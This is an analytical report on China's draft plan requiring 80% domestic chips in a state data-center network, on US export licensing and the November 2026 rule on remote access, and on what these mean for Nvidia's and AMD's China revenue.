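Several facts suggest that the draft plan restates the 2025 ban rather than relaxing it. No outlet has reported that officials withdrew the ban, and a network with only Chinese chips would meet the plan's 80% minimum. Tom's Hardware lists the ban and the plan as successive steps in tightening controls. Bloomberg, the only outlet with sources on the plan, wrote that it would squeeze Nvidia and AMD out, which would be an odd description of a looser rule. All the bidders in China Mobile's recent tender offered Chinese chips, as one would expect under a ban, but the carrier already favored Chinese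 chips before the ban.

If the plan only restates existing policy, it is unclear why officials would write 80% instead of 100%. One possible reason is that the plan would connect existing data centers as well as build new ones. Some older sites contain Nvidia chips, and the 2025 order left open the possibility that more advanced projects could keep theirs. A network that includes those sites could not reach 100% domestic chips without replacing working equipment. The remaining 20% would then cover chips Nvidia sold years ago and bring the company no new orders. No source has confirmed this explanation.

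The argument that the draft plan would extend the 2025 ban is based mainly on the plan's wording. The ban covers AI chips, while the plan, as Fortune described it in July, covers "core technologies, such as chips". That could include memory, storage, network equipment and the ordinary processors that work alongside accelerators.

Chinese officials have restricted such products before. Shanghai's 2024 plan set a separate target for storage, and in 2023 the government banned products of the US memory maker Micron from critical infrastructure. Micron later decided to stop selling server chips in China. If the new network followed this pattern, foreign companies would still be unable to supply its AI chips, and operators could use the 20% for parts that Chinese suppliers can't yet provide in sufficient numbers. AMD could lose more from this than from a limit on accelerators alone, because it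 also sells ordinary server processors. However, Bloomberg's article gives only AI chips as an example, which weakens this reading.

Taken literally, though, the 80% domestic share would loosen the ban by letting operators buy up to a fifth of their chips abroad. The government relaxed its H200 policy two months after the Bloomberg report, when China's leading developers needed more computing power for training. It might do the same for the state network if Chinese chipmakers could not supply enough chips.

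Operators are unlikely to use the full 20% allowance for foreign chips because doing so would require so many imports. If they spent half of the plan's money on AI chips, the allowance would be worth about $5.9 billion a year, enough for roughly 218,000 H200s at $27,000 each. In July, officials were reportedly prepared to approve fewer than 200,000 H200s in total for the private developers that wanted them most. The NDRC would have to approve more than that every year for carriers that have rarely wanted foreign chips.

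The evidence best fits a combination of restatement and extension. All new AI chips would then be Chinese, and the 80% would be a minimum for the network's technology as a whole.

If the 2025 ban applied only in certain provinces, the 80% domestic-chip requirement would tighten the rules elsewhere. It would lower the maximum foreign share from 50% to 20% where the 50% requirement was in force, and set a limit for the first time where it was not.

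The plan's money could matter more than its percentage. Chinese AI data center projects drew more than $100 billion in state funding between 2021 and November 2025, or a little over $20 billion a year, according to a Reuters review of government tenders. The draft plan would average $59 billion a year, although part of that would come from banks and private investors. If the 2025 ban stays in force, it could cover nearly three times as much spending each year as before. Private developers would also have more state money to apply for, and any that accepted it for a new data center could not use Nvidia or AMD chips there.

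## US export licences and the rule on data centers outside China

Because of US rules, Nvidia and AMD lose Chinese business that the draft plan would not affect. The rules keep the companies' newest chips out of China, and since November 2026 they have also restricted sales to data centers in other countries that rent computing power to Chinese customers. The restriction on rented computing could cost Nvidia far more than the 80% requirement.

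### The January 2026 licensing policy

Since 15 January 2026, US officials have reviewed applications to export Nvidia's H200 to China case by case instead of presuming denial. The policy covers chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The chips must also have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out. Stronger chips, such as Nvidia's B200, still face a presumption of denial, so Nvidia could not sell them to China even if the Chinese government dropped its purchasing rules.

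An exporter that wants a case-by-case review has to certify, with supporting data, that

- the exports will not delay any order from a customer in the United States;
- making the chips for China will not use factory capacity needed for similar or better chips for US users;
- total shipments of the chip to China and Macau will be no more than 50% of shipments to customers for use in the United States;
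- the Chinese recipient will screen its own customers, so that unauthorized users can't reach the chips remotely; and
- an independent laboratory will test the chips before they leave the United States.

The exporter must also list remote users who are based in China, Russia, Iran or five other places, or whose parent companies are.

Under the 50% limit, Nvidia can sell China at most half as many H200s as it has shipped to US customers. If the ten approved Chinese buyers all bought up to their caps, they would take 750,000 H200s, worth about $20 billion at $27,000 per chip. To sell that many, Nvidia would need to have shipped 1.5 million to US customers. The total shipped to US customers will grow slowly, if at all, as they move to newer chips.

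Nvidia sold far fewer H200s in China than US licences allowed. Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to the Reuters report in AsiaOne. Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026) reports that only very limited deliveries had begun by mid-July. Nvidia's $2.4 billion of licensed sales in the following quarter came to about 12% of what the ten buyers could have ordered. Chinese import approvals, rather than US licensing, probably explain most of the gap, though the US conditions also took time to meet and some buyers might never have ordered their full amount.

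### Why Taiwan-made chips pass through the United States

The contract chipmaker TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan. Nvidia can't use the January policy to ship the chips directly from there to China, because the policy applies only to exports from the United States. Officials still presume that they will deny a licence to send the H200 to China from a third country.

Nvidia therefore has to bring the chips into the United States first. A laboratory there checks that their speed, memory and links match the licence application. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and no financial interest in any party to the sale. It can test a sample from each batch instead of every chip.

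The detour also lets the US government collect a 25% tariff when the chips enter the country. Because the tariff is a tax on imports, it avoids the constitutional problem with the earlier 15% deal. If customs officers valued an H200 at $27,000, the tariff would be $6,750 per chip, or about $600 million on Nvidia's $2.4 billion of sales. The actual amount could be lower, because a chip's declared value at import may be less than the price a Chinese customer pays. Nvidia can absorb the tariff or pass it on to the buyer.

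US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster. The H200s stored in Hong Kong in November had therefore presumably already been through the US tests and tariff, and needed only Chinese permission to enter the mainland.

### Whether AMD could use the same route

AMD can also apply under the January policy. The rule names AMD's MI325X and the H200 as examples of eligible chips, and the same conditions apply to both. The ten approvals that Reuters reported were for the H200, so they don't show that AMD had a licence or a Chinese buyer for the MI325X. The 50% limit is also likely to be tighter for AMD, which sells far fewer accelerators in the United States than Nvidia.

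AMD designed the MI308 for China, but the policy requires a chip to have been on sale in the United States. If AMD sold none there, the 50% limit would allow no exports. The chip did not depend on the new policy, though, because the US government had already licensed some MI308 sales in August 2025.

### How Chinese companies used Nvidia chips abroad

Chinese companies that couldn't buy advanced Nvidia chips could rent time on them in other countries, as TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* explains. US law allowed this for almost 18 years. In January 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security issued an opinion that its export rules did not cover providing computing power through the cloud, and it confirmed that position in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).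 A data center in Malaysia could therefore buy chips from Nvidia and legally rent them to a Chinese company.

By November 2026, Malaysian data centers had become a key source of Nvidia computing power for China's leading AI companies, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation that Parekh (2026) summarizes in *AI: Threading the US/China Needle, Without Jensen*. Parekh argues that the US government mostly chose this arrangement, and for good reasons. The bureau's opinions support the claim that it was a choice, since officials knew about cloud computing and left it out of their rules.

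Some chips went to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. Since November 2023 the US had required a licence to export advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the company was located. But in May 2025 the Trump administration said it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system from the last days of the Biden administration. The Next Web's *US moves to close the loophole* says this left the subsidiaries' legal position unclear for about a year. One industry source told Reuters that hundreds of thousands of advanced chips may have reached Chinese-linked companies abroad in that time.

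On 31 May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that these subsidiaries needed a licence. The guidance did not require data centers to switch off chips they already had, and Chinese companies could still rent from foreign owners.

Other chips reached China itself in breach of US rules. The research firm SemiAnalysis puts the total at more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026, *No Red Flags*). If each chip needs 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, 1.5 gigawatts would power between 750,000 and a million chips. Nvidia's sales figures for China probably leave out both smuggled chips and those that foreign data centers rent to Chinese customers, so they understate how much of Nvidia's business depends on Chinese demand.

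Nvidia began to restrict the rental business before the government did. In early November, it reportedly told foreign cloud providers that at least 51% of their revenue had to come from outside China (Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*). The article quotes a reaction that the limit "will definitely hurt business", which suggests that some providers had been earning more than 49% of their revenue from Chinese customers.

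### The rule of November 2026

On 16 November the Bureau of Industry and Security filed a rule on remote access to advanced chips. Its stated purpose was to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around limits on chip shipments. According to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council.

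The rule's timing drew attention because Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned a few days earlier. Huang faced scrutiny over ties to an associate at Megaspeed, a company that had reportedly bought Nvidia chips in deals worth $12 billion. Some of the chips may have ended up in China. The resignation increased concern about Chinese companies renting chips in Southeast Asia, according to CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* (2026). It may have sped up the rule but did not prompt it. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* described the rule as long-awaited before it appeared.

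#### Which sales need a licence

Some reports described the rule as a ban on renting advanced US chips to Chinese companies, but it is a licence requirement. According to Morrison Foerster, a seller needs a licence if it knows that

- the chips will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing power to certain companies, and
- those companies have their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another place under a US arms embargo.

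The licence requirement applies wherever the data center is located. It covers advanced chips by technical category, so it includes AMD's accelerators as well as Nvidia's.

Computing power counts as significant above a combined performance score of 12 million. A chip at the top of the range in the January policy scores 21,000, so about 570 of them, or roughly 70 eight-chip servers, would reach the threshold. It would take somewhat more chips if they were weaker, and fewer if they were Nvidia's newest. A foreign data center can therefore still serve a small Chinese firm without a licence. But ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200s in the summer of 2026, and customers of that size would be far over the threshold.

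The owner of several data centers can't avoid the threshold by dividing a customer's work among them if the sites are linked and operate as one. The requirement still applies after the chips are sold, so an owner that bought them for European customers needs a licence to rent them to a Chinese company later. There is an exception for commercial recommenders, presumably the systems that choose which videos or products a user sees. This could matter a great deal to ByteDance, whose business depends on them.

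Data centers, chip factories and exporters must "perform robust due diligence on their customers", including checking for any direct or indirect Chinese ownership, according to the text quoted in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). Nvidia will have to find out who uses its customers' data centers, which is harder than checking who buys its chips.

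#### Five more countries

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, even if no Chinese company will use them. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, determined that these countries pose a "higher-than-normal risk" of chips being diverted. Buyers headquartered in the United States can qualify for an exclusion if the exporter reports the transaction. An American cloud company could therefore keep building data centers in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian one. The American company would still need a licence to rent large amounts of computing power to a Chinese customer.

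Another part of the rule makes it harder for chip designers headquartered in certain places to have advanced chips made abroad. If this stops Chinese designers from using foreign factories, the draft plan's network will rely more on factories in China.

#### Deadlines

The rule took effect on 19 November 2026, without the usual public comment period beforehand. The bureau is accepting comments until 19 January 2027 and could still change the terms.

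Data centers that already provided significant computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days from the effective date, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. If they continue without one, they will "face future export restrictions". This mainly threatens their future supply of chips, so an operator that wants Nvidia's next generation of chips has a strong reason to give up its Chinese customers. The restrictions matter less to an operator that already has all the chips it needs.

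The rule also includes claims about whether earlier arrangements of this kind were legal, and Morrison Foerster calls those claims contestable. The bureau's 2009 and 2014 opinions would give data center owners a good argument if the government tried to punish them for rentals made before November.

### What the rule could cost Nvidia

The investment bank Jefferies estimated that the rule could reduce Nvidia's data center revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the following year, TechCrunch reported on 17 November. This is much more than the other sums at stake in China.

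| Business at stake | Amount |
|---|---|
| Nvidia's H20 sales to China, at their early-2025 rate | $18.4 billion a year |
| H200 sales, if all ten approved buyers bought up to their caps | about $20 billion in total |
| Loss to all foreign chipmakers from the 80% requirement, if the state carriers bought like average customers | $13.3 billion a year |
| Loss to Nvidia from the November rule, as estimated by Jefferies | $44 billion to $62 billion in a year |

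Even the low end of the estimate is more than three times the estimated loss from the 80% requirement, and that second estimate is too high because China Mobile and China Telecom rarely bought foreign chips.

The Jefferies figures imply a very large rental business. At $27,000 per chip, $44 billion would buy 1.6 million H200s. Foreign data centers mostly want newer, more expensive chips, but even at twice the price, that money would buy about 800,000 in a single year. That is near the top of the "hundreds of thousands" that one source thought had reached Chinese-linked companies abroad in about a year. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, because the source may not have counted chips that foreign owners rented out, and Nvidia's data center revenue includes network equipment. Demand for AI computing was also growing fast. The estimate is possible, but only if Chinese rentals grow strongly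 and the government grants few licences.

Nvidia replied that other customers would take the supply. This is a good argument as long as Nvidia can sell every chip it makes, because a chip not sold in Malaysia is then sold in Texas and Nvidia's revenue hardly changes. The US government evidently thought chips were scarce in January, when it made exporters certify that sales to China would not delay American orders. The argument is weaker if other buyers lack the power or buildings to install the extra chips, or if demand for AI computing slows. Nvidia would then have lost customers it could not quickly replace.

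None of this loss would come from the draft plan, which covers data centers inside China. But each government's policy makes the other's more costly for Nvidia. While renting abroad was legal, a Chinese company that couldn't get import approval for H200s could rent Nvidia chips in Johor, and Nvidia kept part of the business. Now that this option is restricted, Nvidia will lose more of the demand that Chinese officials turn away at the border, possibly to Huawei. This mainly affects private companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba.

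Nanos and colleagues wrote on 4 December that they expected more legislation imposing US restrictions, and named two bills known as RASA and MATCH. They thought the earlier arrangements would not return, even though Huang was by then back in charge of Nvidia.

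## Nvidia's China sales and its decision to stop shipping

When Bloomberg reported the draft plan in June 2026, Nvidia had earned almost nothing from AI chips in China for more than a year. Its licensed sales there then recovered to $2.4 billion in the quarter ending 25 October. On 17 November the company told investors it was no longer shipping those products. The draft plan probably had little to do with either change, because most of the known customers were private companies whose own data centers the plan doesn't cover.

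### China's share of Nvidia's revenue

*Segment Information*, edgar.tools' extract from Nvidia's annual accounts, lists three years of revenue from customers headquartered in China or Hong Kong.

| Fiscal year ending | China and Hong Kong | All countries | China's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | $12.3 billion | $60.9 billion | 20% |
| January 2025 | $25.0 billion | $130.5 billion | 19% |
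| January 2026 | $19.7 billion | $215.9 billion | 9% |

The year to January 2025 was the last full one in which Nvidia could sell the H20 to China without a licence. China's share of Nvidia's revenue then fell from 19% to 9%, mainly because sales to US companies nearly doubled, to $149.6 billion. In dollars, revenue from China fell by only about a fifth.

These totals include everything Nvidia sells, from gaming cards to network equipment. The H20 brought in about $4.7 billion of the $19.7 billion in fiscal 2026. Gaming cards must account for some of the other $15 billion, and Chinese companies probably also bought AI chips for their data centers abroad.

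### Billing address, head office and final user

Nvidia used to assign revenue to countries by where it sent the invoice. In the quarter to October 2025, it switched to the location of the customer's headquarters. Neither method shows who ends up using a chip, and Nvidia warns in its accounts that the end customer may be somewhere else.

| Sale | By billing location | By headquarters | Final user |
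|---|---|---|---|
| A Chinese internet company's Singapore subsidiary buys chips for its own data center in Malaysia | Singapore | China | Chinese company |
| A Taiwanese manufacturer buys chips and sells the finished servers to a Malaysian data center, which rents them to a Chinese company | Taiwan | Taiwan | Chinese company |
| A Chinese server maker buys chips and sells the finished server to a German bank | China | China | German bank |

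Nvidia's switch to reporting sales by customers' headquarters added purchases by Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries to the Chinese total. Nvidia still counts rented chips under the buyer's country.

In fiscal 2026 Nvidia recorded only $4.3 billion, or 2% of its revenue, from customers headquartered outside the United States, Taiwan and China, a group that includes Malaysia, Japan, the Gulf states and all of Europe. Yet Jefferies estimated that the November 2026 rule on data centers abroad could cost Nvidia at least $44 billion in a year. If that is roughly right, most of the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad must have reached those data centers through American or Taiwanese firms, such as server makers, and Nvidia's geographic table can't show them.

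The draft plan covers data centers inside China, so the best figures to use are the narrower ones for licensed chips that Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, gives on the company's earnings calls.

### Quarterly sales since early 2025

Sales of AI chips fell much more steeply than Chinese revenue as a whole.

| Quarter ending | Nvidia's total revenue | AI chips sold to China | Share of revenue |
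|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | about $44 billion | $4.6 billion (H20) | 10% |
| July 2025 | $46.7 billion | none | 0% |
| October 2025 | $57.0 billion | about $50 million (H20) | 0.1% |
| January 2026 | $68.1 billion | about $10 million (H20) | under 0.1% |
| April 2026 | $81.6 billion | none known | about 0% |
| July 2026 | $96.2 billion | under $890 million (H200) | under 1% |
| October 2026 | $115.8 billion | $2.4 billion (licensed Hopper products) | 2.1% |
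| January 2027 (guidance) | $130.0 billion | none assumed | 0% |

Two of these entries are inferences. The $10 million is the roughly $60 million Nvidia earned from licensed H20s minus the October quarter's share. The April 2026 entry is based on reports that no H200s had shipped by May.

Nvidia earned the $4.6 billion in H20 revenue in about ten weeks, between the start of its financial year in late January 2025 and the licence requirement of 9 April. The requirement led to the $4.5 billion charge because Nvidia had designed the H20 for China and was left with finished chips and component orders that had no obvious buyer elsewhere. Accounting rules make a company record a loss as soon as it no longer expects to recover what it paid for its inventory.

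In the following quarter, Nvidia sold part of the H20 stock outside China, which brought a benefit of $180 million, or 4% of the original charge. Fortune (2025) described the $180 million as added revenue, but Nvidia (2025) recorded it as the release of a reserve, which reverses part of an earlier loss and so raises profit without changing revenue.

By late August 2025, some Chinese customers had US licences, but Nvidia had shipped nothing under them, according to Nvidia's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025). The company left the H20 out of its guidance for the next quarter. S&P Global (2025) reported that this disappointed investors because the revenue forecast only matched expectations of about $54.5 billion, and some analysts had expected more than $56 billion.

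H20 sales then came to about $50 million. Large orders never arrived, and Nvidia blamed geopolitics and growing competition within China, according to a summary of the November 2025 call by VectorShift, an AI software company. The whole Hopper family, which includes the H20 and H200, brought in about $2 billion worldwide that quarter. A year later, Hopper sales to China alone exceeded that amount.

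That recovery began slowly. H200 shipments to customers in China made up less than 1% of Nvidia's $89 billion in data center revenue in the quarter to July 2026, Kress said on the company's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026). They also lowered Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, which was 75% overall. The 25% US tariff may be part of the reason, if Nvidia absorbed some of it. Memory had also become much more expensive, and the H200 uses a lot of it.

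In the next quarter, licensed sales to China rose to $2.4 billion, AsiaOne reported. Nvidia had forecast total revenue of $108 billion, plus or minus 2%, assuming no revenue from data center chips in China. Without the Chinese sales, revenue would have been $113.4 billion, well above the top of that range.

Nvidia left China out of its guidance in February, May, August and November 2026. Forecasting zero was therefore a cautious assumption, and in August it turned out to be $2.4 billion too low. November was different because the company also said it had stopped shipping to China.

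The exclusion covers only what Nvidia's February forecast called "Data Center compute revenue". Gaming and workstation graphics cards are separate products, and Chinese internet companies had reportedly ordered more than $35 billion worth of the RTX Pro 5500 by October. Nvidia could earn a lot from those orders if both governments let it deliver them, even while its sales of licensed AI chips in China stayed at zero.

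### The draft plan's allowance and Nvidia's revenue

The $2.4 billion was 2.1% of Nvidia's revenue for the quarter and 2.2% of its data center revenue, which Nvidia reported as $107.6 billion.

If operators spent half of the plan's money on AI chips, the draft plan's 80% requirement would leave about $5.9 billion a year for all foreign chipmakers combined. Nvidia's revenue for fiscal 2027 should be about $424 billion, based on its first three quarters and its guidance for the fourth. The table compares several Chinese sums with that revenue.

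| Chinese business | Per year | As a share of Nvidia's fiscal 2027 revenue |
|---|---|---|
| All foreign chip sales allowed by the draft plan, middle case | $5.9 billion | 1.4% |
| The same, if the 80% covers all spending and the full 20% goes on chips | $11.8 billion | 2.8% |
| Licensed Hopper sales, at the pace of the October 2026 quarter | $9.6 billion | 2.3% |
| H20 sales, at the pace of the April 2025 quarter | $18.4 billion | 4.3% |
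| Jensen Huang's estimate of the Chinese market in November 2025 | $50 billion | 12% |

The first two rows are upper limits for the state network. The licensed Hopper sales went mainly to private internet companies, so a 20% limit on foreign chips in the state network would not have reduced those sales.

The $50 billion figure from Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, needs more caution because it estimates what China might buy if Nvidia could offer competitive products there. The US government does not license Nvidia's newest chips for China, and the Chinese government was restricting even older ones. The estimate is a useful measure of what Nvidia thinks it has lost to both governments' policies together, but very little of that loss is due to the draft plan.

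The plan's allowance will also matter less to Nvidia each year if the company grows as it expects. In November, Nvidia forecast that its revenue would grow about 75% in fiscal 2028, which would bring it to roughly $740 billion. The $5.9 billion would then be 0.8% of revenue.

For now, Nvidia could hardly produce more chips even if the plan left it a larger share. In August Kress said customers' forecasts pointed to revenue doubling in the following year, but that limited supply would hold growth to about 70%. The difference is more than $100 billion a year in revenue. The demand estimate is Nvidia's own, and customers can cancel plans, but the estimate would have to be far too high before losing $5.9 billion in sales reduced Nvidia's total.

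### How many H200s the sales paid for

At $27,000 per chip, the October quarter's sales would equal about 89,000 H200s. The July quarter could add at most 33,000 more, since its sales were below $890 million. Even if all 122,000 of these chips were still in Hong Kong, about 478,000 of the 600,000 reported there would have been unsold, worth $12.9 billion.

The figure of 89,000 chips is somewhat hard to reconcile with the reported deliveries of about 10,000 H200s to each of several internet companies. Nine companies would have had to receive that many, and Washington had approved only ten buyers. Distributors may have bought some of the chips and not yet passed them on, or the average price may have been higher, which would mean fewer chips. Kress referred to "Hopper data centre products", which could include complete servers and network equipment as well as single chips. If only five companies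 had bought chips, at 10,000 each, the average price would be $48,000 per chip, which is high but still below the roughly $65,000 that a mainland university paid.

A stock of nearly half a million unsold chips could lead to another charge like the one for the H20. The risk is lower this time because Nvidia also sells the H200 in other countries and demand for older chips is strong. Customers renewing long-term rentals of Hopper chips were paying up to twice the original price, Kress said on the November call, according to a Chinese transcript on the financial portal Eastmoney (2026).

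Nvidia's guidance also suggests that it didn't expect a large loss. In August, Kress said gross margins would reach a low of 71% to 72% in the quarter ending in January 2027, and Nvidia repeated that range in November. A $4.5 billion charge would take about 3.5 percentage points off the margin on $130 billion of revenue, so Nvidia would probably have had to lower the range if it had planned one.

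### Huang's case for selling to China

On 26 August, Nvidia held its first results call since the June report. Kress did not mention the draft plan in her prepared remarks. She attributed the lack of Chinese revenue in the forecast to "ongoing geopolitical uncertainty", which could refer to the actions of either government.

Huang had argued for years that leaving China would strengthen Nvidia's Chinese rivals. A Chinese company that can't buy from Nvidia buys from Huawei or another domestic supplier instead. That supplier then has more money to develop its next chip and more customers to find and report faults. Programmers also learn its software instead of CUDA, so they would be harder for Nvidia to win back even if both governments later changed their policies. In November 2025, Kress similarly warned analysts that Nvidia needed access to China to remain competitive, Fortune (2025) reported.

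The argument extends beyond China because companies elsewhere also use Chinese AI models. On a call with analysts in August 2026, Kress listed Qwen, Kimi, GLM, DeepSeek and MiniMax, all Chinese, among the leading open models that run on Nvidia's chips. Huang said on the call that such models were vital to start-ups and to companies around the world. Anyone can download an open model and run it on their own hardware. If Chinese developers began to adapt their models to Huawei's chips first, foreign users would have a reason to consider Huawei too. That would threaten Nvidia's business outside China, which is much bigger than the business it has lost in China.

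The main argument against selling the chips is national security, the reason US officials gave for the export controls in 2022. Chips sold to a private company rather than the army can still pose a risk, because the company can use them to train a more capable model, which the Chinese government can then use. On this view, Nvidia's sales would speed up Chinese AI development in the short term, whatever their long-term effect on Huawei.

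The two sides disagree mainly about whether each chip Nvidia sells in China replaces a Chinese chip or adds to the country's total supply. If Huawei could fill every order Nvidia lost, Nvidia's sales would take revenue from Huawei and give Chinese developers little extra computing power. But if Huawei was already selling everything it could make, every Nvidia chip would add to the supply.

Chinese policy in 2026 made the second case more likely. Officials allowed small purchases of H200s for training but steered inference to domestic chips, which left Nvidia only the demand Huawei couldn't meet. H200 sales on those terms do little to hold Huawei back, but they still help Chinese developers train their next models.

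Huang's argument is stronger for the period before these restrictions. Chinese companies bought the H20 in large numbers when they could, and Huawei would have welcomed those orders. The high price of H200s on the mainland shows that developers there still preferred Nvidia's chips in late 2026. But Huang's strategy only works if the Chinese government allows its companies to depend on an American supplier, and the government was working to end that dependence from the summer of 2025.

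### Huang's resignation and the new committee

In April 2025, the US government began requiring a license to export Nvidia's H20 chip to China. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge that quarter for excess H20 inventory and purchase obligations. In July, it said the government had assured it that licenses would be granted, but Chinese authorities then discouraged companies from buying the chip. In October, Jensen Huang said Nvidia's share of China's advanced AI chip market had fallen from 95% to zero.

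The board made Kress interim chief executive and hired a recruitment firm to find a permanent successor. Huang offered to return, but the board's new chair, Harvey Jones, turned him down, according to headlines in Caixin.

On 17 November Nvidia announced a board committee to oversee national security and export controls. According to the Eastmoney transcript of that day's results call, Jones said its members would be some of the independent directors, senior outside advisers and lawyers. The committee's task is to improve communication with the US government. Jones did not say that it would approve or reject individual sales.

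Jones told investors that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace", as quoted by Bloomberg in Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). The US government had filed its rule on data centers abroad the day before. A committee that works with all the relevant US agencies should help Nvidia with that rule, which threatens far more of its revenue than losing the H200 sales does. The committee can do nothing about Chinese import approvals or the draft plan's 80% requirement.

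### The halt of 17 November

On the same call, Kress said that "we are no longer shipping licenced Hopper data centre products to China", according to AsiaOne. She gave no reason and did not say when the last shipment had left or whether the halt was permanent. Caixin's Chinese version says Nvidia "will no longer" ship the products. That sounds more like a lasting decision than the original English, which describes only the situation on that day.

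Nvidia most likely stopped shipping because it had nowhere to send more chips. Hundreds of thousands of H200s were already waiting in Hong Kong for Chinese import approval, and further shipments would only have added to them. Nvidia also had good commercial reasons to stop, since the Hopper chips earned less than its other products and used scarce, expensive memory.

Another explanation, from Caixin, is that the new management was clearly more cautious about China than Huang had been. The timing supports this, as Kress announced the halt five days after Huang resigned, on the same day the new committee was announced. Nvidia would also want to avoid a dispute over chip exports while its former chief executive was facing questions about links to China. But Caixin's only evidence is the halt and the guidance, and Nvidia had already left China out of its guidance under Huang.

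If a lack of Chinese import approvals stopped the shipments, Nvidia could resume them soon after the Chinese government approved the imports, because the chips were ready and the US had licensed ten buyers. But if the board had become unwilling to sell, Chinese approval alone would not be enough. The available facts fit the first explanation better. Nvidia was still making these sales in the quarter that ended 18 days before Huang resigned, and the stockpile was already public when he did.

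There is little reason to think the draft plan caused the halt. The plan had been public for five months by then, and in that time Nvidia's licensed sales to China rose from almost nothing to $2.4 billion. The plan and the halt are indirectly connected. The NDRC drafted the plan and also controlled H200 purchases, so the two policies probably share the aim of replacing American chips.

### Guidance without China

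Nvidia forecast revenue of $130 billion, plus or minus 3%, for the quarter to January 2027, again assuming no data center compute revenue from China, according to the company's release in TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion* (2026). That 3% is $3.9 billion, more than Nvidia's total licensed sales to China in the previous quarter.

The forecast looks slightly stronger than it is because the quarter has 14 weeks instead of the usual 13. Total revenue would rise 12% from the October quarter, but revenue per week would rise only about 4%. Including another $2.4 billion from China would have raised weekly growth to about 6%. The lost Chinese sales noticeably reduce growth for a single quarter, even though they are a small part of total revenue.

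According to *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations* (Wheatley, 2026), Kress also raised the growth forecast for fiscal 2028 from 70% to 75%, although many investors had wondered whether she would withdraw it after Huang's departure. She attributed the increase to better supply and continuing demand. Nvidia raised the forecast the same day it announced the halt, so its managers evidently did not think the company needed licensed sales to China to grow.

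Huang was back in charge of Nvidia by 4 December, according to Nanos and colleagues at SemiAnalysis, despite the board's statement two and a half weeks earlier. He had spent years pressing for access to China and is more likely than an interim chief to try to restart sales there. To sell many chips there, Nvidia would still need the NDRC to approve far more than the roughly 10,000 that each large buyer had received.

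## AMD's China sales and its position under the plan

AMD sells far fewer AI chips in China than Nvidia once did, but it depends on China for a larger share of its revenue. In 2025, 22% of AMD's revenue came from customers with billing addresses in China or Hong Kong. The only AI chip sales in China that it disclosed for that year totaled $390 million, about 1% of its revenue. Much of the rest of its China revenue probably came from PC and server processors, and the draft plan's 80% requirement might also cover the server processors.

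### The MI308 charge and the sales that followed

The US licence requirement of April 2025 led AMD to take an $800 million charge in the June quarter for inventory and related costs of the MI308, its accelerator for China (AMD, 2026). The charge equaled about 10% of AMD's revenue for the quarter, and Nvidia's $4.5 billion charge for the H20 was about the same share of its own quarterly revenue. AMD's charge turned an operating profit of $666 million into a loss of $134 million.

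AMD recovered almost half of this charge by the end of the year. AMD (2026) reported in February that it had begun shipping MI308s under US licences and had sold about $390 million worth to China in the fourth quarter. It also released about $360 million it had set aside for losses on the chip, which reduced the net charge for 2025 to about $440 million.

AMD's China sales and the released reserve together added $430 million to gross profit, but only about $70 million of that came from the sales. Their gross margin was 18%, compared with about 55% for the rest of AMD's business.

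Even so, AMD's China sales that quarter were more than six times the roughly $60 million Nvidia earned from licensed H20s over two quarters. AMD may have benefited because Chinese officials had aimed their notices mainly at the H20. But it has not named its buyers, and the sales soon fell.

| Quarter ending | AMD's total revenue | MI308 sales to China | What AMD's guidance assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
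| September 2025 | $9.2 billion | none | none |
| December 2025 | $10.3 billion | about $390 million | none |
| March 2026 | $10.3 billion | "not material" | about $100 million |
| June 2026 | $11.5 billion | no figure in the results | no figure given |
| September 2026 | $13.4 billion | no figure reported | no figure given |
| December 2026 (guidance) | about $17 billion | not yet reported | no figure reported |

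AMD (2025) said it had no MI308 revenue from China in the September 2025 quarter. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), the company left the chip out of its forecasts for that quarter and the next, so its guidance did not include the $390 million.

In May 2026 Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, told analysts that revenue from AI accelerators had fallen modestly from the previous quarter "because of the China transition", according to the call transcript (AMD, 2026). Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at Bernstein, asked twice whether that revenue would have grown without the drop in Chinese sales. Jean Hu, the finance chief, replied only that China revenue was not material. She was evidently referring to accelerators, since AMD's total Chinese revenue is material.

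AMD therefore never confirmed that it sold the $100 million it had forecast. If it sold that much, its sales in China fell by $290 million, and a smaller decline in its total accelerator revenue would mean that sales elsewhere grew. Outsiders can't check this because AMD doesn't publish its accelerator revenue.

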